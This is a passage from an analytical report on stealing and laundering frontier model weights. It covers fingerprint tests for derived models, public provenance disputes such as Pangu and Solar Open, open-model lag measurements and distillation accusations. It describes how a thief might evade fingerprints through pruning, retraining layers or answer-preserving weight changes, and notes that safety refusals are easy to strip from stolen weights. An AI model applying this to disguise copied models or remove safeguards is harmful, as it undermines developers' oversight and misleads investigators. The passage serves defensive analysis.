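The upcycled models gave some of the strongest matches. For Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, Zhang and Goldstein report a p-value of 10⁻³⁶¹'⁰⁴⁹. That figure depends on an idealised model of random rotations, so it doesn't represent real odds. However, a control experiment supports the method. The researchers trained four small models, using two sets of random starting weights and two datasets, and only models with the same starting weights matched. Critics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE alleged that it was an upcycled model too.

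The evidence for heavily pruned models is weaker. One of HuRef's scores was zero for every Sheared-LLaMA model. SELF gave a distance of 23.25 for the 1.3-billion-parameter version before its developers trained it further. That counts as a match only because the threshold is 24, which Zhang and colleagues chose after studying a similar set of models.

### Why replaced parts can still match

Conversion is cheap because it keeps most of the weights, and the checks detect those same weights, which explains most of these results. In a model with the dimensions of Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward parts hold about 64% of the weights, attention 32% and the embeddings 4%. Goldstein and colleagues assumed that most of a model's knowledge lies in the feed-forward parts and the embeddings, so they kept both and trained the feed-forward parts gently to avoid damaging them.

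The Stanford test should therefore recognise a model converted by this method. The feed-forward parts are trained on at most 700 million further tokens, less than a thousandth of the 750 billion after which Llemma still matched Llama-2-7B. SELF might do worse, because it relies on the attention matrices, which the conversion trains much harder.

Keeping the weights is not the whole explanation, though. Zhang and Goldstein discarded the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced them with zeros for a different vocabulary, and trained the whole model on 12 billion tokens. MDIR's p-value is at most about

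n! × exp(−c² / 2),

where n is the length of each embedding and c measures how closely the rotation matches a simple reordering. Here n is 896, so a perfect match gives a c of 896, and the bound is informative only if c exceeds about 102. After 1.64 billion tokens, c was 94.5 and the result was not significant. By 3.28 billion tokens it was 180, with a p-value of 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰, and at the end of training it was 326.

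More training made the replaced embeddings easier to trace. The layers kept from the original model had been trained on inputs in a certain form, so the new embeddings had to match that form to be useful. After only 1.64 billion tokens of training, 110 of the 896 embedding positions lined up with the original, where chance would give about one. An owner could have identified the model from that count alone, unless the thief had also reordered the positions.

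Sheared-LLaMA shows a similar pattern in one test. Further training to repair the 1.3-billion-parameter version after pruning reduced its SELF distance to the source model from 23.3 to 16.8. But a second HuRef score fell from 0.49 to 0.35, which means the repair weakened that trace.

In the Stanford experiments, layers retrained from random weights still matched. The match was weakest in layer 31, where the training largely failed, with an error of 2.3 compared with about 0.005 in most layers. The test still gave a value of about 10⁻²⁶ there, and the values in the other 31 layers ranged from 10⁻¹⁷⁴ to 10⁻⁶¹⁴.

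### Where the argument may fail

Retraining a layer this way also takes little compute, which weakens the claim that a thief has to keep the old weights to save money. Each trial took 10,000 training steps on batches of 5,000 random inputs. By the usual rule for training compute, repeating this for all 32 layers would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 0.004% of Llama-2-7B's original training compute. In attention replacement, too, each new part learns from the internal outputs of an old one. These outputs contain far more information than the model's final answers, so the new part learns quickly, but they also apparently lead it to similar hidden units.

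Nobody knows whether this holds when a thief replaces every layer at once. Small errors would then build up from one layer to the next, and the thief would probably have to train the whole model to correct them. Nobody knows how much that training would cost either, or whether the trace would survive it. The estimate of 0.004% is therefore a lower limit for this kind of replacement, and it does not measure the quality of the result.

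If the thief trains the new parts from random weights and does not copy internal outputs, the cost rises towards that of distillation. By the earlier estimate, training a new student of the same size on 100 billion tokens takes a laundering share of 6.7%, about 140 times the share for attention replacement. A thief who kept only the embeddings would keep 4% of the weights and have to relearn nearly everything else, and MDIR could use those embeddings to identify the source.

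StripedHyena combines some components of Mistral-7B with others of a different design. It shows that a test can miss a partly replaced model if it compares the wrong parts. The table gives the results for StripedHyena's embeddings and first layer from a version of the Stanford test that can compare one matrix at a time.

| Component | p-value against Mistral-7B |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
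| Attention: query | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰ |
| Attention: key | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attention: value | 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁴ |
| Attention: output | 0.01 |
| Feed-forward: gate | 0.52 |
| Feed-forward: up | 0.72 |
| Feed-forward: down | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁰ |

The gate and up matrices, which the robust test normally uses, show no connection. An investigator who had tested only those matrices in the first layer would have found nothing. The exact guarantee for hidden units doesn't extend to every other component, so the Stanford researchers conclude only that the two models probably share the embeddings and some attention matrices. Each test uses different weights, so a thief would have to remove the traces from the embeddings, the attention and the feed-forward parts to escape all three.

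A thief can also weaken the evidence by pruning more of the model. The Sheared-LLaMA results suggest that this works to some extent. The 1.3-billion-parameter version measured further from Llama-2-7B than the 2.7-billion-parameter version did, and the Stanford test missed a layer in the smaller one. But the smaller model keeps less than a fifth of the original's parameters. A thief who stole a frontier model and released one a fifth of its size would probably be competing with small models that cost far less to build.

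A thief could also combine a conversion with changes to the weights that don't affect the model's answers. In the Stanford experiments, such changes reduced the three HuRef scores for Llama-2-7B and two of its descendants from nearly 1 to between 0.03 and 0.16, about the same as for unrelated models. The robust Stanford test still recognised all three models. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of changes might evade MDIR. They ran attacks with added noise and attacks with a new vocabulary separately, so their results don't show how well MDIR would work against a thief who both converted and disguised the model.

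## Public disputes over where a model came from

Companies sometimes release derived models without saying what they started with. Since 2024, rivals, hobbyists and anonymous critics have disputed the origins of several released models. The alleged source was usually an open model that others may build on, so the complaint was more often about honesty or credit than about theft. The disputes still show what kinds of evidence expose a derived model in practice and what happens when the evidence is weak.

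### Miqu and Llama3-V

In January 2024, an anonymous account posted a model called Miqu-70B on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Users suspected that it came from Mistral, a French developer, because it answered much like the company's paid models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon settled the question by confirming that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model, which Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2-70B. Mensch also said that the leaked copy carried a watermark, but he did not say whether it had helped trace the leak.

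In June 2024, a user complained on GitHub that the makers of Llama3-V, a Stanford model that answered questions about images, had copied MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from the Chinese open-source group OpenBMB. Zhang and Goldstein describe how critics tested the model by showing it rare inscriptions from oracle bones, which carry an ancient form of Chinese writing, and asking for the modern characters. Few developers would have trained a model to read these, so a model that could do it had probably inherited the skill from another model. The Llama3-V team withdrew the model after the public comparison.

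The inscriptions worked like a planted mark, but a model distilled from MiniCPM might also have learned to read them, so the test is better evidence of a copied skill than of copied weights. Zhang and Goldstein also warn that such tests depend heavily on the choice of questions, since models with separate origins often give nearly identical answers to open-ended prompts.

### Pangu Pro MoE

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, an open model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed on GitHub that Huawei had upcycled it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) sets out the group's evidence.

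Their test uses the standard deviation, which measures how widely numbers spread around their average. They calculated it for each of the four attention matrices in every layer, which reduces a model with 48 layers to four lists of 48 numbers. They then put the lists on a common scale and calculated the correlation between two models' lists. A correlation of 1 means the lists rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no such relationship.

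The correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.927, with 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the key, 0.939 for the value and 0.973 for the output matrices. Most pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The feed-forward matrices of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also showed similar patterns. The method identified several documented derivatives too, including the upcycled Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B.

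Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. It said that the model was not made by further training another manufacturer's model, that its architecture contained important innovations, and that it was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied*, 2025). The company also pointed to its design for dividing the work evenly among the model's experts (Zhang, *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*, 2025).

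Zhang also reports that commenters questioned whether standard deviations can establish that one model came from another. Their doubt is reasonable because the spread of the weights often changes gradually from layer to layer, as Yoon and colleagues assume when they compare models with different numbers of layers. Forty-eight values on a smooth curve contain much less information than 48 independent measurements. If the spread rose steadily with depth in two unrelated models, their correlation would be close to 1. Some pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9, and these models may share ancestry or only a design and a training recipe.

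Reordering the numbers in a matrix doesn't change their standard deviation, so a thief can't evade the test by shuffling units. But the developer also can't use shuffled copies to calculate an exact p-value, because every copy would get the same score as the original. Instead, the developer has to estimate the false-alarm rate by comparing models known to be unrelated.

The results of those comparisons are mixed. When Zhang and Goldstein ran the method on LeaFBench, a collection of models with known relationships, it classified 99.6% of pairs correctly, slightly better than HuRef and much better than REEF. But in the SeedPrint experiments, it gave a false match a higher score than it gave Pangu and Qwen. Yoon and colleagues had warned that the method may not work below a billion parameters, so one result from small models doesn't discredit it for large ones.

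A good benchmark score may not be enough to support an accusation. One fingerprinting method found 99.2% of the related pairs in LeaFBench with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one in a hundred suspect models were a derivative, testing 10,000 suspects at those rates would correctly identify about 99 derivatives and wrongly flag about 99 other models. An accuser who checks many models before finding a match needs much stronger evidence than one who already had a reason to suspect a particular model.

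The evidence from outside the weights did not settle the matter either. Huawei's published code contained a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team, which shows that Huawei had reused some of Qwen's code, but code can be reused without the weights. Huawei said that it followed open-source licences and marked such code clearly. Pangu also has a different tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, but this doesn't rule out a shared origin. Yoon and colleagues guess that Huawei gave the unfamiliar tokens new random embeddings, and in the MDIR experiments, Zhang and Goldstein could still identify a model after replacing its tokeniser and retraining it.

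The dispute produced no agreed answer. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy remained, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. Alibaba had not commented when Zhang wrote about the dispute three days after the accusation. Zhang and Goldstein still described the model's origin as unclear in February 2026. Both sets of weights are public, so investigators can apply tests with better-understood error rates.

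Yoon and colleagues also treat Pangu as proof that a fingerprint can survive enormous amounts of training. They give Huawei's claimed total as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another. Alibaba reported 18 trillion for Qwen2.5, so the further training would amount to 72 to 83% of the original tokens, about twice the proportion for Llemma. But this conclusion holds only if Huawei misrepresented the model's origin while reporting the token count accurately, and Yoon and colleagues accuse Huawei of possible fabrication in the same technical report. If Huawei trained the model from scratch, there was no inherited fingerprint to survive. We therefore can't use this case to determine how much training a fingerprint withstands.

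### Solar Open 100B

A dispute in South Korea six months later ended much more clearly. The government was funding five teams to build language models independently and planned to eliminate one in January 2026. According to KoreaTechDesk, a model had to start from random weights and have a complete training record to qualify. The start-up Upstage entered Solar Open 100B. On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, head of another start-up, Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived the model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

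Ko's evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the models' LayerNorm weights. These weights rescale the numbers that pass from one part of a model to the next. They are nearly all positive, so two lists of them point in roughly the same direction even if the models are unrelated. For two unrelated lists that both have mean m and standard deviation s, the expected cosine similarity is about

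m² / (m² + s²).

If the standard deviation is a fifth of the mean, this gives 1 / 1.04 ≈ 0.96, almost the figure that Ko reported.

Subtracting each list's mean before the comparison removes the problem and gives the Pearson correlation. *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, by Ko's company, Sionic AI, made this correction and withdrew the company's technical conclusion. The correlation with GLM-4.5-Air was about 0.01 for Solar Open and about 1 for INTELLECT-3, which its developer had openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air. Phi-3.5-MoE, an independent Microsoft model, had a cosine similarity to GLM of about 0.99 in the most similar layers, the same as Solar Open, but a Pearson correlation of only 0.02. Comparing GLM with one unrelated model would have exposed the error before Ko published the claim.

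Upstage responded on 2 January with a public presentation to about 70 people, also streamed online. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. In the logs, the loss started high, as expected of a model with random weights, and improved gradually over about three months.

Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. According to DigitalToday, he said that the LayerNorm weights made up only 0.0004% of the model, so the other 99.9996% was completely different. But Ko had compared only the LayerNorm weights, which could not show whether the rest differed. Kim also said that the models shared about 80,000 tokens, or 41% of Solar Open's vocabulary, whereas tokenisers from one family usually overlap by more than 70%. As a share of GLM's smaller vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, the overlap is 53%. Either figure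 suggests that Upstage built its own tokeniser, but a company can change the tokeniser and keep the weights.

Ko apologised on 3 January for publishing the claim without checking it more rigorously. The ministry's experts later accepted that Upstage had trained the weights itself. They criticised how it had credited other work, which they considered an ethical shortcoming rather than a technical failure. Upstage had already corrected a licence notice in its code. As with Pangu, the traces of someone else's code looked suspicious but did not show where the weights came from.

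The training records answered Ko's accusation because it was about copied weights. They would be less useful against an accusation of distillation, because the logs of a student model trained from fresh weights would show much the same gradual improvement. An investigator would have to find out where the training data came from and whether another model had supplied probabilities or answers.

A second team in the same competition did reuse weights. Lee (2026), in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, reports that developers compared the vision encoder of a Naver Cloud model, the part that processes images, with the encoder from Alibaba's Qwen and found a cosine similarity of 99.51%. Cosine similarity was more informative here than for Solar Open because most weight matrices contain positive and negative numbers that average close to zero, so unrelated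 matrices score near zero.

Naver acknowledged using the encoder and called it an engineering decision. The ministry eliminated the company on 15 January. On scores alone, NC AI would have been the only team eliminated, according to Asia Business Daily. In a transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), an official said Naver had stated in its own technical report that it used another model's weights unchanged for video and audio. Outside developers had therefore matched weights that Naver had made no serious attempt to hide.

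### Composer 2

Cursor, an American company that makes programming software, launched its Composer 2 model in 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Users found references to Kimi and asked for an explanation. Cursor then confirmed the connection, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Moonshot said Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial arrangement through another company, Fireworks AI.

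Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2. Cursor's training would then have taken

0.75 / 0.25 = 3

times as much compute as the base model. Its successor, Composer 2.5, started from the same version of Kimi. Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total this time, according to handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, which is 5.7 times the base model's compute.

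If a thief had spent that much on laundering, the laundering share would be 300% for the first model and 570% for the second. But Cursor spent it to improve the models' programming ability, not to hide their source. The figures come from Cursor, and they measure computation, not how much the weights changed. Cursor used reinforcement learning, which may change the weights less than pretraining would with the same amount of computation.

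The model's origin came out through the references to Kimi and the company's confirmation, not through a comparison of weights. Customers use Composer through Cursor's software, so outsiders can't run an open-box check on it. The case therefore doesn't show whether an intrinsic mark would survive so much training, but a name can still reveal a model's source after a company has trained it further with several times the original compute.

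### What the known cases leave out

The table separates evidence from the models' weights or answers from everything else.

| Model | Weights or answers | Other evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miqu-70B | Answers resembled Mistral's | Statement by Mistral's chief executive | Confirmed |
| Llama3-V | Read rare inscriptions | Complaint on GitHub | Withdrawn |
| Pangu Pro MoE | Average correlation of 0.927 with Qwen | Qwen notice in code; different tokeniser | Denied; unresolved |
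| Solar Open 100B | Cosine similarity of 96.8%, later shown to be uninformative | Training logs and checkpoints | Accuser apologised |
| Naver's vision encoder | Cosine similarity of 99.51% with Qwen | Naver's technical report | Confirmed; team eliminated |
| Composer 2 | No published comparison | References to Kimi; company statement | Confirmed |

In the confirmed cases, nobody seems to have tried hard to remove intrinsic marks. Mistral and Cursor trained their models to improve them, and Naver left the encoder unchanged. Zhang and Goldstein observe that developers of derived models almost never rearrange the attention weights in ways that preserve the model's answers, although a thief could do so as a disguise. They found no such changes in LeaFBench, so high detection rates on collections like it show how well the tests work on undisguised models.

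Successful laundering would leave no public case. Ten thieves who each had a 10% chance of exposure would produce one case on average, and so would a hundred who each had a 1% chance. We can't tell these situations apart by counting exposed models. We also can't infer from the lack of sophisticated public cases that sophisticated laundering is rare or fails.

The source models in these disputes, Llama 2, MiniCPM, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, were all available for strangers to compare with a suspect, so many more people could look for a match than with a stolen, unreleased frontier model. However, the owner of an unreleased model may have private records and planted marks that outsiders lack. A thief would also have to remove names from the software and train the model not to identify itself as the original. That takes little compute, but one missed reference could reveal the source even after expensive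 work to remove other fingerprints.

Mistaken accusations also affect how hard it is to launder a stolen model. Upstage had to defend itself within a day while its place in a national project was at risk, and it could do so because it had kept good records and was willing to show them. Another innocent developer might have incomplete logs or trade secrets it can't reveal, and its refusal to share records would look much like a thief's.

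To avoid false accusations, developers can accuse others only when the match is overwhelming. The stricter they are, the less a thief has to change, because the thief may be able to dismiss a moderately high similarity score as another statistical error. The Stanford tests largely avoid this problem when both sets of weights are available, but it remains when the developer can only query the suspect model and finds an ambiguous similarity in its answers.

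## How long a stolen frontier model keeps its advantage

However well a thief hides a stolen model's origin, the model loses value as others catch up. The thief gains the difference between the stolen model and the best model they could have had without it. They already have a good alternative, because anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights. In 2026 the strongest of these come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). A thief with enough chips to run a stolen frontier model can usually run the best open one too. The gap between open models and closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers, therefore gives a first estimate of what a theft is worth.

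### Four months or six

Epoch AI measures this distance with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score per model. The index needs many benchmarks because models soon solve nearly all of an easy one and may solve almost none of a hard one. Epoch uses all the results to estimate both how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

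Epoch AI found that the best open model trailed the best model of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it identified the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. Its earlier measurement, for January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

Epoch uses a lenient rule for deciding when an open model has caught up with a closed one. It recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November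 2025, scored 153.5. By score alone, Kimi was at least five months behind at release, but the margins of error overlap so much that the two could be equally capable.

Epoch's estimates of how fast the best score has risen since 2024 are 14 and 15 points a year. One point is therefore worth about

365 / 14.5 ≈ 25 days,

and four months are worth about 5 points. Yet when Epoch measured the gap in points directly, it found an average of 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Eight points correspond to 200 days, or six and a half months. Most of the mismatch probably comes from the 5% rule, since the stricter rule's six months fits the 8 points well. A thief who wants to know when its own models will match the stolen one should use the longer figure.

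The conversion from points to months is accurate to within a month or two at best, because capability rises in steps when companies release new models. Epoch compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

### What government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, found a larger gap. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It assumes that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

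p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

and finds the values that best fit the results. It then reports capability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The closest match to DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

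DeepSeek's own results would put the lag at about two months, while CAISI's put it at eight, but DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on the problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. On PortBench, a private benchmark built by CAISI in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on the public ones. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because CAISI committed to its tests beforehand.

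*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, covered only hacking skills. It estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, which each model could attempt five times. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. The best known, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a Claude model released nearly seven months before it. The institute is less confident in this figure because it has only a few such networks.

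It also warned that open models might not repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. The next test supported this warning. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 was still clearly better than GLM-5.2, and it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts.

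| Comparison | Tester | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Best open models, 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months (7 points) |
| Best open models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule (8 points) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only, July 2026 | UK AISI | 4 to 7 months |

Later in the year the measurements diverged. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that in October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 3%, down from 15% earlier in 2026. The figure compares DeepSeek's score of 81.1 on one benchmark, LiveBench, with Anthropic's 83.4. Converting such a percentage into months requires knowing how fast the leading score rises, and scores bunch together when the best models already solve most of a test. In the same month,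 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

By November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* was suggesting that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months, because their developers had less access to rented American chips and found it harder to learn from American models. The best American model then scored 65 on a widely used index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model scored 47. A recent change in the firm's method accounts for part of the difference. The nine-month figure is a journalist's projection, but most of the measurements fit a lag of four to eight months for released models.

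### The age of the stolen copy

These figures describe a model on the day its developer releases it. A thief may get it earlier or later than that. If g is the rival's normal lag in months, u the number of months before release at which the theft happens, and a the number of months after release, the lead is roughly

L = g + u − a,

where either u or a is zero. With a lag of six months, stealing a model two months before its release gives a lead of eight months. Stealing it four months after release gives two. Preparation and laundering then use up part of whatever remains.

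The gap to unreleased models is probably larger than any published figure. Epoch can only score models with enough public benchmark results, and it notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. It lists a Google DeepMind mathematics system as unreleased and unscored. If a company keeps a model private for half a year, stealing it during that time can give a thief up to six more months of advantage, and outsiders may not know the model exists.

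A stolen model also stays the same while other models improve, and a model near the top can fall behind quickly. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A thief who sold access to a stolen model would face the same competition, including from the victim.

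The formula may understate the gain because it treats the rival's own progress as fixed. A rival can use the stolen model to write code, generate training data and grade experiments, which would help it finish its next model sooner. It could also do some of this with a paid subscription once the developer releases the model.

### Learning from American models without stealing them

When a company sells access to a model, rivals can train their own models on its answers. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described making synthetic training data as one common use of distillation. Companies now need good examples of reasoning, programming and software tool use to build models, and these are hard to find elsewhere.

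In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. Fox News reports that Anthropic counted about 24,000 fake accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, over periods of weeks to months. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company had "high confidence" in its findings.

Sixteen million exchanges make a small dataset. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion, less than a thousandth of the 18 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for training Qwen2.5. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, they would cost about $400,000. That is too little text to give a model general knowledge, but plenty to teach particular skills to a model already trained on internet text.

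The US government made a broader accusation on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They alleged that Moonshot alone had used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3.

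The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies date the campaigns from late 2024. They allege that by mid-2026 Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from two leading American models, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5. They also object to DeepSeek's claim of a $5.6 million training run, because that sum leaves out the cost of the data the company allegedly took. They say only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness".

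The agencies say companies that work this way "see significantly shorter AI development timelines", as quoted in CNA's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*. Press accounts of the advisory don't give the number of months saved, which would be difficult to work out because an investigator would need to know how good Kimi K3 would have been without American data.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a common and neutral technique, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the US government acted against Chinese firms. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited China's progress to its own scientific strength.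 Moonshot declined to comment to AFP, and The Next Web received no response from any of the six companies.

A company that distills another developer's model can train its own model further and may improve on the original in areas it cares about. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent therefore went too far when he said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," as quoted in AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. He is right, though, that a customer can't copy a model before its developer offers it for sale.

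### What the weights add

If the American agencies are right, the Chinese models behind the measured gaps already include what their developers learned by distilling Claude and GPT. A thief with the weights could still gain the four to eight months that remain. The gain would be the same if China is right that distillation contributed little. The dispute matters more for the future, because if the agencies are right, blocking distillation would increase both the American companies' lead and the value of stealing their weights.

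A thief who has the weights doesn't need the developer's permission to use the model. Companies that distil through public interfaces, by contrast, have to disguise their requests. They spread them over several cloud providers and resellers to avoid detection, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). When one route was closed, their systems automatically switched to another, according to the intelligence agencies' account in The Next Web. Blocking one route therefore does little to stop these companies. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the US government's plans will trouble China's AI companies much.

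The agencies also advise developers who suspect distillation to alter their models' answers subtly, without telling the customer. A rival could then train for months on spoiled data, a risk that someone running the stolen weights doesn't face.

The thief can also generate as much text as its chips allow. Suppose the stolen model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Generating a token then takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations. A thousand chips of the type used earlier for cost estimates, working at 10% of their peak speed, would produce about

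(1,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.1) / (2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 490,000 tokens per second.

At that rate, the 16 billion tokens would take nine hours. The campaigns that Anthropic described needed weeks or months and thousands of accounts.

Each of those tokens would also be more useful. The thief can record the full probabilities, which make distillation more efficient. It can also read the model's complete reasoning, which commercial services often hide. According to The Next Web, the agencies describe customers who try to get around this restriction by asking a model to imagine and narrate how it reached an answer. The result is a reconstruction that may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

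The weights also contain abilities that the developer doesn't sell. The public versions of the US models restrict help with hacking, but the British and American institutes switched off those safeguards for the Kimi K3 tests. A customer who distils a public version will see few examples of hacking, which might help explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at it than expected from its general rankings. A headline in The Decoder also names distillation as a possible cause, though nobody has tested the idea. A thief can remove most safeguards, and UK AISI considers training to refuse harmful requests easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights.

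### Forecasts of theft between states

No one has publicly documented the theft of a frontier model, so estimates of how far one would close the gap between two countries are judgements. The best-known estimate comes from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario with supporting forecasts that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in 2025. In the scenario, the leading Chinese company is about six months behind its American rival in mid-2026. China steals the American company's best model in early 2027, and by that autumn the Chinese company is about two months behind. The scenario doesn't isolate the effect of the theft, because China also concentrates its chips and researchers in a single project during those months.

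Six months looks like a good guess, given the measurements from 2026. Two months is much less certain, because it depends on the assumption that AI systems will do a large part of AI research by then, so that a stolen model speeds up the thief's own work.

RAND's report on securing weights examines how hard they would be to steal. It describes five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand the most capable states pursuing a top priority. It supports the judgement that a determined state could steal the weights of a poorly defended developer, but it doesn't estimate how many months the state would gain.

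Sella Nevo's suggestion that stolen weights might put an attacker years ahead is hard to reconcile with the gaps measured since. At 14.5 points a year, a two-year lead would require a stolen model 29 points above anything the attacker could otherwise use, but the average gap to open models was 8 points. A lead of years is plausible only if the developer has a very strong unreleased model or the attacker can't use the open ones.

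Even a few months can matter to governments. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that democracies can slow AI development only as much as their lead over China allows. On that view, a theft that cut a six-month lead to two months would take away four months the US could have spent making its models safer. But when Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, none had a clear answer.

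### The rival's own computing power

Stolen weights spare a rival the original training run, but it still needs chips to run the model and to do any further training. The table gives Epoch's estimates of how much training compute the main Chinese companies have been using. Epoch labels the last three speculative and says the others are likely to be about right.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) |
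|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, and Grok 4 took about 86 times as much. Yet six months after Grok, Kimi scored slightly higher on the Capabilities Index (148.2 against 147.4). Better methods evidently made up for much of the difference in compute, possibly with help from distillation.

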